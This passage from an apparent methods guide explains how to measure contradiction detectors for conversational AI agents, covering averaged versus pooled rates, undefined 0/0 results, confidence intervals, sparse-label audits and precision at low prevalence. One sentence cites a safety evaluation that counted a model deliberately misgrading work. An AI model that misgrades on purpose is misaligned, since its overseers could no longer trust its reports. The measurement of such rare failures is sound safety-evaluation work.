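A pooled true-positive rate avoids 0/0 because it adds up the counts from all trials before dividing. A clean trial adds zero to both the numerator and the denominator, so the evaluator doesn't need a rule for it. The pooled rate is undefined only if the whole test contains no contradiction.

When each contradictory trial contains exactly one contradiction, the pooled rate equals the average of the per-trial rates. If some trials contain more, the two can differ widely. Suppose nine of ten contradictory trials contain one contradiction each and the tenth contains eleven, for a total of 20. One detector catches eight of the nine single contradictions and none of the eleven. Another catches seven of the nine and all eleven. Both detectors average 80% over the trials, but their pooled rates are 40% and 90%.

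| | Average over the ten trials | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|
| First detector | 8/10 = 0.80 | 8/20 = 0.40 |
| Second detector | 8/10 = 0.80 | 18/20 = 0.90 |

The average gives every contradictory conversation the same weight, while the pooled rate gives every contradiction the same weight and can therefore depend heavily on one bad conversation. If the eleven contradictions all repeat the same wrong check-in time, they arguably test the detector only once. Baygin and colleagues constructed a case with 700 segments of data from ten people, in which the pooled accuracy was 0.857 but the average per person was 0.691. Three people with many segments dominated the pooled figure. An evaluator with trials of very unequal length should report both rates.

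Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found two formulas in use under the name "macro F1". The first computes F1 for each class and averages the results. The second averages precision and recall separately over the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. With "contradictory" and "clean" as the classes, the invented test scores 0.69 by the first formula and 0.73 by the second. Opitz and Burst prove that the gap can be as large as 0.5, and they give an example in which the formulas rank two classifiers in opposite orders. They recommend the first formula because the second can give high scores to heavily biased classifiers.

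### Conversations in which no contradiction was possible

A trial may have no contradiction because the agent stayed consistent when it could have slipped, or because the design gave it no opportunity to slip. At least three kinds of design have the second effect:

- The agent made no comparable claims. An evasive agent is an example, and so is an agent whose only task is to ask questions.
- No question returned to an earlier topic, as would have happened if the ferry traveller had stopped after asking about parking.
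- The condition ruled contradiction out. The conversation may have ended after the agent's first answer, or the researchers may have written consistent replies for the agent in advance.

These designs produce misleading results when an evaluator reports each condition separately. Suppose the user returned to an earlier topic in half of the 200 invented conversations and never did in the other half, and all ten contradictions occurred in the first half. A program that replaces 0/0 with 0 would report a true-positive rate of 0.80 for the first condition and 0.00 for the second. A reader might conclude that the detector fails when users never return to an earlier topic, but the second condition contained no contradictions to detect. Its entry should be a dash, with the note "0 of 0".

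The agent's own contradiction rate needs different treatment. A rate of zero is an observation about the agent, and counts toward its average, if the agent had a chance to contradict itself and did not. The rate is also undefined when there was no such chance.

| What happened in the trial | Agent's contradiction rate | Detector's true-positive rate | Detector's false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
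| The agent contradicted itself | Counts as a contradiction | Counts as a catch or a miss | Does not count |
| It could have, but did not | Counts as an observed zero | Undefined | Counts |
| It had no opportunity | Undefined | Undefined | Counts |

In the marshmallow experiments by Bogdanov and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's rate of 0.0 per cent was an observed zero. When an agent held out in a trial, it wrote nothing to check, so a zero entered for that trial would have been a zero by construction.

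The table of false alarms in *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) distinguishes observed zeros from missing results. The study tested whether agents report their progress at the right moments in a task, and included several positions where no report was due. At one of these, in the middle of a chain of actions, GPT-4.1 had 240 opportunities to raise a false alarm and raised none, so its entry is 0.0 per cent. Its entry for another position is a dash, because that pilot run did not include GPT-4.1. An entry of 0.0 there would wrongly imply that the model had been tested and had raised no false alarms.

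The same table is also a reason for caution about the last column of the summary above. GPT-4.1 raised a false alarm every time at two other positions, so a rate measured on one kind of clean case may be a poor guide to the rate on another. Conversations in which the agent never returned to a topic are probably easy for a contradiction detector to classify as clean, so measuring false positives only on them may give a lower rate than measuring on conversations where the agent repeats or rephrases its claims.

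### When the earlier statement never reached the detector

Sometimes a conversation contains a contradiction, but the detector never receives the earlier of the two statements. The conversation may be too long for the detector's input, a topic filter may have discarded the pair, or a record like VISTA's may have dropped the earlier claim.

In these cases the denominator is not zero. The contradiction is real and the system as a whole has missed it, so the miss belongs in the system's true-positive rate. But it reveals nothing about how well the detector compares statements that it does receive. If the detector can flag only contradictions for which it has both statements, the rate splits into two factors:

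- True-positive rate of the system = (share of contradictions for which both statements reach the detector) × (true-positive rate on those contradictions)

In Zahweh and colleagues' test on Wikipedia passages, the topic filter passed 84.2 per cent of the contradictions. The judge caught 59.5 per cent of all contradictions, or about 71 per cent of those that passed the filter. Even a perfect judge could have caught no more than 84.2 per cent with that filter.

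In the invented test, the two misses might both have come from long conversations whose beginnings the detector never received. The system's rate would still be 8/10, but the detector would have caught all eight contradictions in the text it received. Supplying the missing turns would help the team more than replacing the detector.

A missing statement doesn't always force the true-positive rate to zero. The *TWIST* tests showed that a judge may flag a contradicting draft because of other clues in it. But if a judge's input is identical for clean and faulty runs, its flags can't depend on the contradiction, and it can catch one only by chance.

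### What software returns

Many evaluators will never choose a rule for 0/0, because their software has a default. In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, `recall_score` returns 0 with a warning if there are no real positives. The `zero_division` setting can make it return 0 without the warning, 1, or NaN ("not a number"), which marks the result as undefined. With NaN, the function leaves undefined values out of any average.

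The documentation includes a small set of test data that can stand for three conversations with three checked replies each:

| Conversation | Contradictory replies | Flagged replies | True-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | 0/0 |
| 2 | First, second and third | First, second and third | 3/3 |
| 3 | Second and third | First and second | 1/2 |

Under scikit-learn's documented rules, the average over the three conversations is 0.50 with the default setting, 0.83 if undefined values become 1, and 0.75 if the function leaves them out. The pooled rate is 4/5, or 0.80. All four figures come from the same flags on the same replies, and a paper could report any of them as "recall".

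Other libraries differ. tidymodels, a collection of R packages, returns "NA" (not available) with a warning when there are no real positives. When averaging over several classes, it removes the missing values, again with a warning. Lightning AI's *Recall* and a function from PyTorch's TorchEval library both substitute 0, and the *Recall* documentation notes that this may affect the overall score. Two teams could therefore run the same detector on the same conversations, average the per-trial results, and report 0.80 and 0.04 because one worked in R and the other in Python.

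Baygin and colleagues point out that such substitutes are conventions, not errors in the library or mathematical values of the measure. Their own program returns "not a number" whenever a denominator is zero. This is the safest default for averaging over trials, because a single undefined value makes an ordinary average undefined, so the evaluator has to notice the problem and decide how to handle it.

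There is also a theoretical case for assigning a fixed value when a score is undefined. Pries, van de Bijl and colleagues (2023), in *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification*, wanted to find the best score a classifier can get without looking at its input. To compare all such classifiers, they needed a value even where a measure was undefined. They considered always using 0, but where a lower score is better, this would reward classifiers for making the measure undefined. They therefore assigned each measure's worst possible value.

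Assigning the worst possible value works well for a measure like precision, which is undefined when a detector flags nothing, because the detector can avoid the penalty by flagging something. It can't avoid an undefined true-positive rate, which occurs when the agent never contradicts itself. The worst true-positive rate is 0, so applying this rule to every clean trial would bring back the ceiling. Pries and colleagues compare classifiers on a single test set, where all of them would receive the same 0, so their argument doesn't support averaging such zeros over conversations.

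### A protocol that keeps "not applicable"

*PsyInterviewee* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule to score language models that play patients in mental-health interviews. One of its scores, "longitudinal consistency", runs from 1 to 5. A judge looks for pairs of statements about the same fact, person and period, and labels each pair as stable, contradictory or repaired.

To score 5, a simulated patient needs at least three stable pairs covering at least two facts. The statements in at least one pair must be five or more turns apart, and there must be no contradictory or repaired pairs. A patient with some stable pairs but not enough for a 5 scores 4, so the scale distinguishes a consistent record based on many comparisons from one based on few. If the judge finds no comparable pair, the score is "not applicable".

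The overall score for truthfulness is a weighted average:

- Overall score = 0.60 × clinical grounding + 0.20 × specificity + 0.20 × longitudinal consistency

If one component is not applicable, Zhang and colleagues leave the overall score undefined. They do not replace the missing component with 5 or 0, or share its weight between the other two. Suppose a patient scores 4 on grounding and 4 on specificity but never returns to an earlier fact. The overall score would be 4.2 with a 5 for consistency, 3.2 with a 0, and 4.0 with the weight shared out. These differences would come entirely from a property that the interview did not test.

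Under this rule, agents may have averages based on different interviews. An agent that becomes evasive with the most difficult patients would have those interviews left out of its average. Yeadon and colleagues faced a similar problem with their physics solutions, because some models did not return a usable verdict in every condition. To keep the denominator the same, they compared each model's recall across four conditions using only the solutions for which it had given a usable verdict in all four. With simulated patients, an evaluator could compare agents only on the interviews in which all of them were testable, and report separately how many interviews this excludes.

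### Finding the problem in a published table

Zhang and colleagues require each result to include the number of valid cases. Their main table gives only averages, but a reader can infer one of the missing counts. The table covers 30 patients for each system, and one judge's consistency scores for a system called SAPS average 4.414. Thirty whole-number scores can average 4.400 or 4.433, but nothing in between. A total of 128 points over 29 patients gives 4.414. Presumably, one of the 30 interviews had no comparable pair and the researchers left it out, as their rule requires.

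The same arithmetic can reveal zeros in a detector's average. If ten trials contain one contradiction each and the rest contain none, the true-positive rate must be a multiple of 0.1. A correct calculation therefore can't give 0.04, but dividing eight detections by all 200 trials does. If a table covers several detectors or agents, a reader can also compare each rate with the share of trials that contained a contradiction. Rates that never exceed this share suggest that the evaluator entered zeros for the clean trials.

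Another check uses accuracy. Accuracy is a weighted average of the true-positive rate and specificity, with the prevalence as the weight on the true-positive rate. Baygin and colleagues rearrange this relation to calculate the prevalence that a set of published figures implies:

- Implied prevalence = (accuracy − specificity) / (true-positive rate − specificity)

In the invented test, accuracy is 0.895 and specificity is 0.900. The true prevalence is 5 per cent.

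| Reported true-positive rate | How the evaluator treated clean trials | Implied prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | Left them out | 5% |
| 0.04 | Entered 0 | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | Entered 1 | −5.6% |

The second figure would mean about one contradictory trial in 200, but the team found ten. The third is impossible because an accuracy of 0.895 is lower than both 0.900 and 0.99, so it can't be a weighted average of them.

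The check needs precise figures. In one of Baygin and colleagues' examples, an accuracy of 0.89, a true-positive rate of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 fit any prevalence from 0 to 20 per cent, because each figure could have been rounded. With four decimals, the range narrows to 9.9–10.1 per cent. If the true-positive rate and specificity are almost equal, the formula gives no useful answer even with precise figures.

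A mismatch shows only that the figures do not all come from one pooled table of counts, which can happen without anyone making a mistake. In another example, Baygin and colleagues averaged correct scores over five parts of a data set, and the averages implied a prevalence of 21.26 per cent when the real one was 20 per cent. To find the cause of a mismatch, a reader needs the four counts. Baygin and colleagues include these in their reporting checklist, along with the averaging method and the software's setting for division by zero.

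## What a few contradictions, or none, can show

A correctly calculated true-positive rate can still be far from the detector's real rate. In the invented test, the rate of 0.80 comes from only ten contradictory trials. If the team ran 200 more conversations with the same agent, the same detector might catch six contradictions out of ten, or eleven out of twelve. A confidence interval gives the range of real rates that are reasonably consistent with the observed rate.

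### The interval around 8 out of 10

Many textbooks give the 95 per cent interval for a rate r observed in n cases as r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n). The square root is the standard error, which measures how far an observed rate typically falls from the real one. If a detector catches 8 out of 10 contradictions, the formula gives 0.55 to 1.05, although no rate can exceed 1. If it catches all 10, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 1 to 1, although ten catches can't prove that the detector is perfect.

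The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It considers every possible real rate p, calculates the standard error from p instead of from the observed rate, and keeps p if the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of it:

- |0.80 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/10)

A real rate of 0.60 passes, because the observed rate is 0.20 away and the limit is 0.30. A real rate of 0.40 has the same limit but is 0.40 away, so it fails. Solving for the values of p at which the two sides are equal gives the ends of the interval. With z = 1.96, the general solution is:

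- (r + z²/2n ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If a detector catches 8 out of 10 contradictions, the confidence interval for its recall runs from 0.49 to 0.94, so it could be missing about half of all contradictions or only about one in seventeen. Even a detector that caught all ten would have an interval from 0.72 to 1.

For samples of 40 or fewer, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, recommend either the Wilson interval or the very similar Jeffreys interval. They also show that the textbook interval can get worse as the sample grows. If the real rate is 0.5 per cent, the textbook interval contains it 94.5 per cent of the time with 591 observations, but only 79.2 per cent of the time with 592. The drop occurs because, with 592 observations, the interval for a sample with exactly one case ends just below 0.5 per cent, and about 15 per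 cent of samples this size have exactly one case. Contradiction rates per reply are often this low, so the problem affects estimates of prevalence too.

The invented test measures the false-positive rate much more precisely because it has 190 clean trials. With 19 false positives in those 190 trials, the Wilson interval is 0.065 to 0.151.

A rate reported in a large evaluation can also be based on very few cases. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, gave language-model agents a calculator that sometimes returned a wrong value, and used an automatic detector to check whether the agent then used that value. In a pilot with 30 problems per model, the detector could reach a decision on only eight wrong values for one of the models, so each of the eight changed that model's rate by 12.5 percentage points.

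### How many conversations a test needs

Adding clean conversations does not make the estimate of the true-positive rate more precise. Minus, Coley and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events*, studied what makes such estimates reliable, using simulated data based on records of about three million mental-health visits. Their models predicted whether a patient would harm themselves within 90 days. They varied the size of the dataset from 5,000 to one million records and the share of records with an event from 0.46 to 1.84 per cent, and repeated each combination 2,500 times. The reliability of sensitivity (the true-positive rate) depended on the number of events, and that of specificity on the number of records without one. Sensitivity was still reliable at a low event rate if the dataset was large enough to contain many events.

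Minus and colleagues used the same records to train each model and to estimate its performance through cross-validation, so a shortage of events could harm both the model and the estimate. An evaluator with a finished detector only needs to estimate its performance, but a shortage of contradictions can still harm that estimate. In the Wilson formula for the true-positive rate, n is the number of contradictory trials and excludes the clean ones.

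At a prevalence of 5 per cent, finding 50 contradictory trials takes about 1,000 conversations. If the detector catches 40 of the 50, the interval runs from 0.67 to 0.89, or about 11 points either way. *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems* (2026) suggests a similar minimum of roughly 50 cases in each class for drawing curves that show how a detector's errors change with its threshold. It adds that the number depends heavily on how much certainty the evaluator needs.

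The number of contradictions needed grows quickly for more precise estimates. The next table uses the textbook formula, which is adequate for planning at these sample sizes, and assumes a true-positive rate of 0.80.

| Margin either way | Contradictory trials needed | Conversations at 5% prevalence | Conversations at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 points | 50 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 5 points | 246 | 4,920 | 24,600 |
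| 2 points | 1,537 | 30,740 | 153,700 |

These figures are averages. A thousand conversations at 5 per cent prevalence could easily contain 40 or 60 contradictory trials, so a team that needs at least 50 should plan for more than a thousand conversations or keep collecting them until it has 50 contradictory trials.

Sometimes a team only wants to know whether a detector meets a required standard. Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, give a formula for the sample size. For a true-positive rate with independent cases, it reduces to:

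- Contradictory trials needed = (1.645 + 0.842)² × R(1 − R) / (R − R₀)²

R is the rate the team expects and R₀ is the standard. With 1.645, a detector that only just fails to exceed the standard has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing, and with 0.842, a detector with the expected rate has an 80 per cent chance. To show that a detector with a real rate of 0.80 does better than 0.70, a team would need about 99 contradictory trials, which would take nearly 2,000 conversations at 5 per cent prevalence.

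Comparing two detectors on the same conversations has a similar difficulty. Suppose a second detector catches six of the ten contradictions, all of which the first also caught. The only evidence that the first is better is the two contradictions that it alone caught. If the detectors were equally good, both differences would favour the same detector half the time by chance. It would take at least six differences, all favouring the same detector, to bring that chance below 5 per cent.

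### Contradictions in the same conversation

Counting every contradiction separately can overstate the sample size. Ten long conversations might contain 50 contradictions, but several of them may repeat the same mistake, and a detector that misses one of these will probably miss the others.

A rough correction for correlated results is to divide the number of contradictions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number in each conversation and ρ is the correlation between the detector's results within a conversation. With five contradictions in each conversation and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 3, so the 50 contradictions count as about 17 independent ones. The margin of error around a rate of 0.80 then grows from 11 to 19 percentage points.

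Real conversations contain unequal numbers of contradictions, and the evaluator seldom knows the correlation. Hong and colleagues use a method that requires neither equal numbers nor a known correlation. It treats the whole conversation as the independent unit:

- Standard error = √(sum over conversations of (contradictions caught − R × contradictions present)²) / (total number of contradictions)

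R is the pooled true-positive rate. In the earlier example of ten conversations, one detector caught eight of the nine single contradictions but none of the eleven in the tenth conversation, so its pooled rate was 0.40. Treating the 20 contradictions as independent gives a margin of 21 points either way, while the formula above gives 46. The tenth conversation accounts for most of the difference, because the detector caught 4.4 fewer contradictions there than expected at the pooled rate. The 46-point figure is still rough, because the formula needs many more than ten conversations to be reliable.

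Hong and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 50 to 200 groups of 100 to 300 observations. When all the observations in a group were strongly correlated, ordinary 95 per cent intervals for sensitivity contained the true value only 20 to 33 per cent of the time, while the corrected intervals contained it 92 to 94 per cent of the time. When the correlation faded with distance, the ordinary intervals contained the true value 74 to 89 per cent of the time. The shortfall should usually be smaller in dialogue tests, because few conversations contain a hundred contradictions.

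Whole conversations may also be related. If a team generates 200 conversations from 20 scripts, the ten that share a script may all lead the agent into the same contradiction. Adeniji and colleagues had this problem because they gave each model the same 500 arithmetic questions twice, with different random faults in the calculator. They therefore also calculated intervals with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws questions at random, keeps all the runs for each question drawn, and measures uncertainty by the spread of the recalculated rates. A team with 20 scripts could resample the scripts in the same way.

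### When nobody finds a contradiction

Suppose the team tests another agent in 200 conversations and careful readers find no contradictions. The detector's true-positive rate is then undefined, but the team can still put an upper bound on how often the agent is likely to contradict itself.

If the agent's real rate is p per conversation and the conversations are independent, the chance of 200 clean ones is (1 − p)^200. At a rate of 5 per cent, this chance is about 1 in 28,000, so that rate is almost impossible. At 0.5 per cent it is 37 per cent, so a clean result would be unsurprising. The upper limit is the rate at which the chance falls to 5 per cent:

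- (1 − p)^n = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996
- p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small

This is the rule of three, which gives 3/200, or 1.5 per cent, for 200 clean conversations. An agent that contradicted itself in 1 per cent of conversations would still have a 13 per cent chance of producing 200 clean ones in a row.

By the same rule, some published zeros are weak evidence of a low rate. GPT-4o-mini's contradiction rate of 0.0 per cent in the marshmallow experiments came from 15 texts. The exact calculation gives an upper limit of 18 per cent, well above the 4.6 per cent that the same study reported for Devstral-Small.

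In preliminary tests for *Privacy Washing*, a panel of three language models judged 47 pairs of statements from categories that the main study left out, such as data security and retention, and confirmed none as contradictory. The paper reports a 95 per cent interval of 0 to 7.5 per cent for the rate of confirmed contradictions. In the categories that the study kept, the panel confirmed about 11 per cent of pairs, so the excluded ones probably had a lower rate, but they could still have contained some contradictions. The rule of three would give an upper limit of 6.4 per cent for 47 pairs. The published limit is higher because the interval is two-sided, with 2.5 per cent at each end, which changes the 3 in the rule to about 3.7.

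The limit of 1.5 per cent for 200 trials also holds only if readers notice every contradiction and every conversation gave the agent a chance to contradict itself. If readers notice only 80 per cent of contradictory conversations, the limit rises to about 1.9 per cent. If half of the conversations never returned to an earlier topic, only 100 trials count and the limit is 3 per cent. None of these limits applies to users who question the agent more persistently than the test did.

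Applied in reverse, the rule gives a lower limit on the real true-positive rate of a detector that has caught every contradiction so far. If it has caught ten out of ten, the rate is probably at least 0.74, since a detector with a lower rate would have less than a 5 per cent chance of catching them all. If it has caught two out of two, the limit is only 0.22.

### Estimating rates too low to count

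By the rule of three, a team would need about 3,000 conversations with no contradictions to show that an agent contradicts itself in fewer than one in 1,000. A limit of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, describe a method that needs fewer trials. It makes a failure common in an altered model, then works back to its rate in the original. They also point out that safety evaluations often report zero failures when the data only set an upper limit on the failure rate. One study they cite found no cases of a model deliberately misgrading work in 2,800 attempts, but by the same rule the true rate could be as high as about 0.1 per cent.

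Their main example is code that compares two secret passwords or keys. Safe code takes the same time whatever the inputs are, while an ordinary equality test can leak information through its running time. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write the safe version. Both before and after this training, 2,000 attempts typically contained no failures, so counting failures directly could not show whether the training had helped without a few hundred thousand attempts.

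ALE has three steps:

1. Amplify. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). ALE compares these probabilities before and after the extra training and shifts them in the opposite direction. A number α measures the shift. The trained model is at α = −1 and the original at α = 0, and higher values undo the training more and more strongly, so failures become more common.
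2. Locate. ALE generates text at several values of α and measures how far the probabilities have moved from those of the original model. From this it chooses a value at which failures should be common but not yet close to their maximum. Nobody has to label any text at this stage.
3. Estimate. ALE generates a fresh batch at the chosen value, and a program or person labels each text as a failure or not. The token probabilities of the failures also show how quickly they would become rarer as α decreased. One batch therefore gives both the failure rate and its slope.

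If α* is the chosen value, P* is the failure rate there and s is the slope of the logarithm of the rate, the estimate at another value β is:

- Estimated rate = P* × e^((β − α*) × s)

In the password example, 124 of 1,024 attempts (12 per cent) failed at α = 4.5. The trained model is 5.5 units away, so a small error in the slope has a large effect on its estimated failure rate. The estimate would be about 17 failures per million attempts if the rate fell by a factor of five with each unit, and about 59 per million if it fell by a factor of four.

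Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 estimates with independent direct counts. Some of the real rates were only a few in 100,000. Each batch had 1,024 labelled attempts, and the second step scanned more attempts without labels. Of the 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the direct counts. The larger errors included one estimate that was about eight times too low and another that was five times too high. This accuracy is enough to distinguish one failure in 1,000 from one in 100,000, but not to detect a 30 per cent improvement.

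The main assumption is that the logarithm of the failure rate changes linearly between the altered model and the real one. As a check, ALE calculates a second estimate from the same batch, weighting each failure by its probability in the real model divided by its probability in the altered one. This estimate does not rely on the linear assumption, but it works only if the altered model produces the same kinds of failure as the real one. In one test, the altered model produced none of the failing programs found in the direct count, and the weighted estimate was about 1 per cent of the counted rate.

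ALE also needs the token probabilities of both models, which outside evaluators often can't get for commercial systems, and extra training that changes how often the failure occurs. Reichherzer and colleagues tested it only on Qwen3-8B with fixed prompts and short pieces of code. An evaluator could try it on dialogue by fixing a conversation up to a certain point, such as the ferry traveller's question about what to pack, and estimating how often the next reply contradicts an earlier one. But contradictions can take many forms, so the altered model might produce different ones from the real agent. The method would also estimate only how often the agent contradicts itself, and would not show how many contradictions a detector catches.

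### Contradictions that nobody has labelled

In the invented test, people read all 200 conversations. A team with thousands of conversations will usually have people check only the ones the detector flags. If people had done that in the test, they would have read 27 conversations, confirmed eight contradictions and never seen the two that the detector missed. The detector would appear to have caught eight out of eight contradictions instead of eight out of ten.

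Reading a random sample of the unflagged conversations can reveal misses. If the team reads 40 of the 173, the chance that the sample contains neither of the two misses is (133/173) × (132/172), or 0.59. Each miss in the sample represents 173/40, or about 4.3, unflagged conversations.

| Misses found | Probability | Estimated misses in all 173 | Estimated true-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0 | 8/8 = 1.00 |
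| One | 0.36 | 4.3 | 8/12.3 = 0.65 |
| Both | 0.05 | 8.7 | 8/16.7 = 0.48 |

No audit result gives the correct true-positive rate of 0.80, and the most likely result, finding no misses, suggests a perfect detector. The estimated number of misses would average two over many random audits, but the team carries out only one. Finding no misses is also weak evidence that the detector misses few contradictions. Even with 11 misses among the unflagged conversations, which would make the true-positive rate only 8/19, or 0.42, an audit of 40 would find none about one time in twenty. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the two actual misses, the team would have to read 134 of the 173 unflagged conversations.

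#### Reading some groups more heavily

If the detector gives scores, an audit can find more misses for the same amount of reading. The team divides the unflagged conversations into groups, or strata, by score and reads a larger share of those just below the threshold. It then weights each result by the size of its group divided by the number read from that group. Suppose 30 of the 173 unflagged conversations scored just below the threshold and the other 143 scored lower. If the team reads all 30 and a random ten of the 143, each conversation read from the first group has a weight of 1 and each from the second has a weight of 14.3.

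If both misses have middling scores, the team finds both and correctly estimates the rate as 0.80. But if one has a low score, the team will probably not read it and will estimate 8/9, or 0.89. In the 7 per cent of audits that include it, the estimate falls to 8/(8 + 1 + 14.3), or 0.34. Weighting therefore saves effort only if the detector gives most misses scores near the threshold. The team must also sample at random within each group and leave no group out.

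Both kinds of audit assume that the readers' labels are correct. With so few real misses, even a low error rate can distort the estimate. If readers wrongly saw a contradiction in 1 per cent of the 171 clean unflagged conversations, a complete reading would add about 1.7 false misses to the two real ones, and the estimated true-positive rate would fall from 0.80 to 0.68. A second reader should therefore check every miss an audit finds.

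#### Using the overlap between two detectors

A second detector can also show what the first one missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. The same calculation applies to contradictions after people have confirmed the flags of both detectors:

- Estimated total = (confirmed by detector 1 × confirmed by detector 2) / (confirmed by both)

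Suppose a second detector finds five of the ten contradictions in the invented test, four of which the first detector also found. The estimated total is 8 × 5 / 4, or 10, which happens to be correct. The first detector's estimated true-positive rate is 4/5, or 0.80. With such small numbers, one contradiction makes a large difference. If the detectors had shared only three, the estimated total would be 13.3 and the rate 0.60.

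The method assumes that the detectors' misses are independent, so that a contradiction the first detector missed is no harder for the second to find. This is often untrue. Two detectors that compare statements in pairs will both miss the ferry fares that conflict only as a group of three, and both will find an obvious reversal. This makes their overlap large and the estimated total too low. If the detectors specialise in different kinds of contradiction, their overlap will be small and the estimate too high. A team should therefore choose two detectors that work in different ways, but even then it can't confirm independence from the overlap alone.

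### Evidence from privacy policies

A pilot for *Privacy Washing* shows how many contradictions a first filter can miss. The pilot used passages from the privacy policies of 60 companies, paired into 1,138 possible contradictions. An NLI model flagged 71 of the pairs. A panel of three language models confirmed 126 as contradictory, but 112 of these (89 per cent) had scored below the NLI model's threshold, many of them at exactly zero. If the panel had checked only the flagged pairs, it would have confirmed 14 contradictions.

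The panel was unreliable, so these figures don't show that the NLI model missed 89 per cent of real contradictions. The panel rejected 57 of the 71 pairs the model flagged, while a human reviewer considered 45 of the 71 genuine, 19 borderline and seven false. The model and the panel agreed on 14 (7.7 per cent) of the 183 pairs that either had flagged. Applying the overlap formula to these unconfirmed flags would give 71 × 126 / 14, or 639 contradictions, more than half of all the pairs. People would have to check both sets of flags before the formula could give a meaningful estimate.

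The pilot also defined contradiction more broadly than a test of dialogue would. It counted a reassuring promise as contradicted if a practice described elsewhere undermined the impression the promise gave, even if both statements could be true. An NLI model trained on stricter examples would miss some of these cases.

A later run of the full study, with different models, gives further evidence of hidden cases. Under the original procedure, a similarity filter discarded some of the flagged pairs before the panel judged them. The panel then confirmed at least one contradiction in the policies of 13.0 per cent of the companies in the newer collection. When the panel also judged the discarded pairs, the figure rose to 20.3 per cent.

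## False alarms, precision and corrected rates

The detector in the invented test flags 27 of the 200 conversations, and 19 of those flags are false alarms. Its precision is therefore 8/27, or about 0.30, even though it catches four in five contradictions and wrongly flags only one in ten clean conversations. Its flag rate of 13.5 per cent also overstates the true contradiction rate, which is 5 per cent.

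### Precision depends on prevalence

Let π be the prevalence, R the true-positive rate and F the false-positive rate. Of all conversations, a share πR contain a contradiction and receive a flag, while a share (1 − π)F are clean and receive a flag anyway. This gives:

- Precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

In the invented test, precision is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), or 0.30. Dividing the correct flags by the false ones separates the effect of the conversations from that of the detector:

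- Correct flags per false alarm = π/(1 − π) × R/F

Here the first factor is 1/19 and the second is 8, so there are 8 correct flags for every 19 false alarms. When contradictions are rare, reducing false alarms improves precision much more than catching extra contradictions. Catching all ten contradictions would raise the detector's precision only to 0.34, while halving its false-positive rate would raise it to 0.46.

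The next table applies the same detector, with R = 0.80 and F = 0.10, to test sets with different prevalences.

| Prevalence | Share flagged | Precision | F1 | Accuracy | Accuracy of never flagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 24% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 5% | 13.5% | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.895 | 0.95 |
| 1% | 10.7% | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

The same detector's F1 falls from 0.84 on a half-and-half test set to 0.43 in the invented test. Many published scores for contradiction detectors come from half-and-half sets, so they would be much lower on ordinary conversations.

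Accuracy has the opposite problem. It stays high while the flags become almost useless. In the invented test, never flagging anything is more accurate than using the detector, because it avoids 19 false alarms and loses only 8 correct flags. A detector is more accurate than never flagging only if more than half of its flags are correct, which for this detector requires a prevalence above one in nine.

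Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, examined which common measures change with prevalence. Accuracy and F1 change, but macro recall, the average of the true-positive rate and specificity, does not. It is 0.85 for this detector in every row of the table, and 0.50 for one that never flags anything. Macro recall is therefore better than accuracy or F1 for comparing detectors across test sets, but it doesn't show how much work the flags will cause. At a prevalence of 1 per cent it is still 0.85, although 93 per cent of the flags are wrong. An evaluator should also report precision at the prevalence expected in use.

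Changing the prevalence can reverse the ranking of two detectors. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested whether language models could identify invented or incorrect references in scientific papers. About 54 per cent of the references in their main test set were faulty. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91 per cent of these but also flagged 70 per cent of the correct ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 48 per cent and flagged 5 per cent. DeepSeek had the higher F1, at 0.73 against Gemini's 0.63. But at a prevalence of 2 per cent, which Kim et al. consider realistic for a conference, about one in six of Gemini's flags would be correct and only one in 39 of DeepSeek's. F1 would then be 0.24 for Gemini and 0.05 for DeepSeek.

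### False alarms in a working system

Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, describe this problem at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. Its judges check the tools' replies for failures such as factual errors, excessive praise and truncated text. Many of the judges examine a single reply without the earlier turns, so in that respect their task is easier than detecting contradictions. Over six months the judges made 2.5 million evaluations and reported 140,000 failures. A second model re-examined the reported failures and confirmed 6 per cent of them.

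The team reworded the instructions so that only clear, serious failures counted, chose a judge model for each type of failure, and for most types required several runs of the same judge to agree before raising a flag. On 2,482 test cases, flags fell from 4,002 to 88, while confirmed failures among them rose from 24 to 43. Precision therefore rose from 0.6 to 49 per cent.

Even after these changes, half the flags were wrong. The 21 judges had made about 52,000 decisions on the test cases, so the 45 remaining false alarms were a false-positive rate of only about 0.09 per cent. A rate of 1 per cent would have produced about 520 false alarms alongside the 43 real failures. Rohlfs and colleagues conclude that even a 1 per cent rate produces far more false alarms than real failures when failures are rare.

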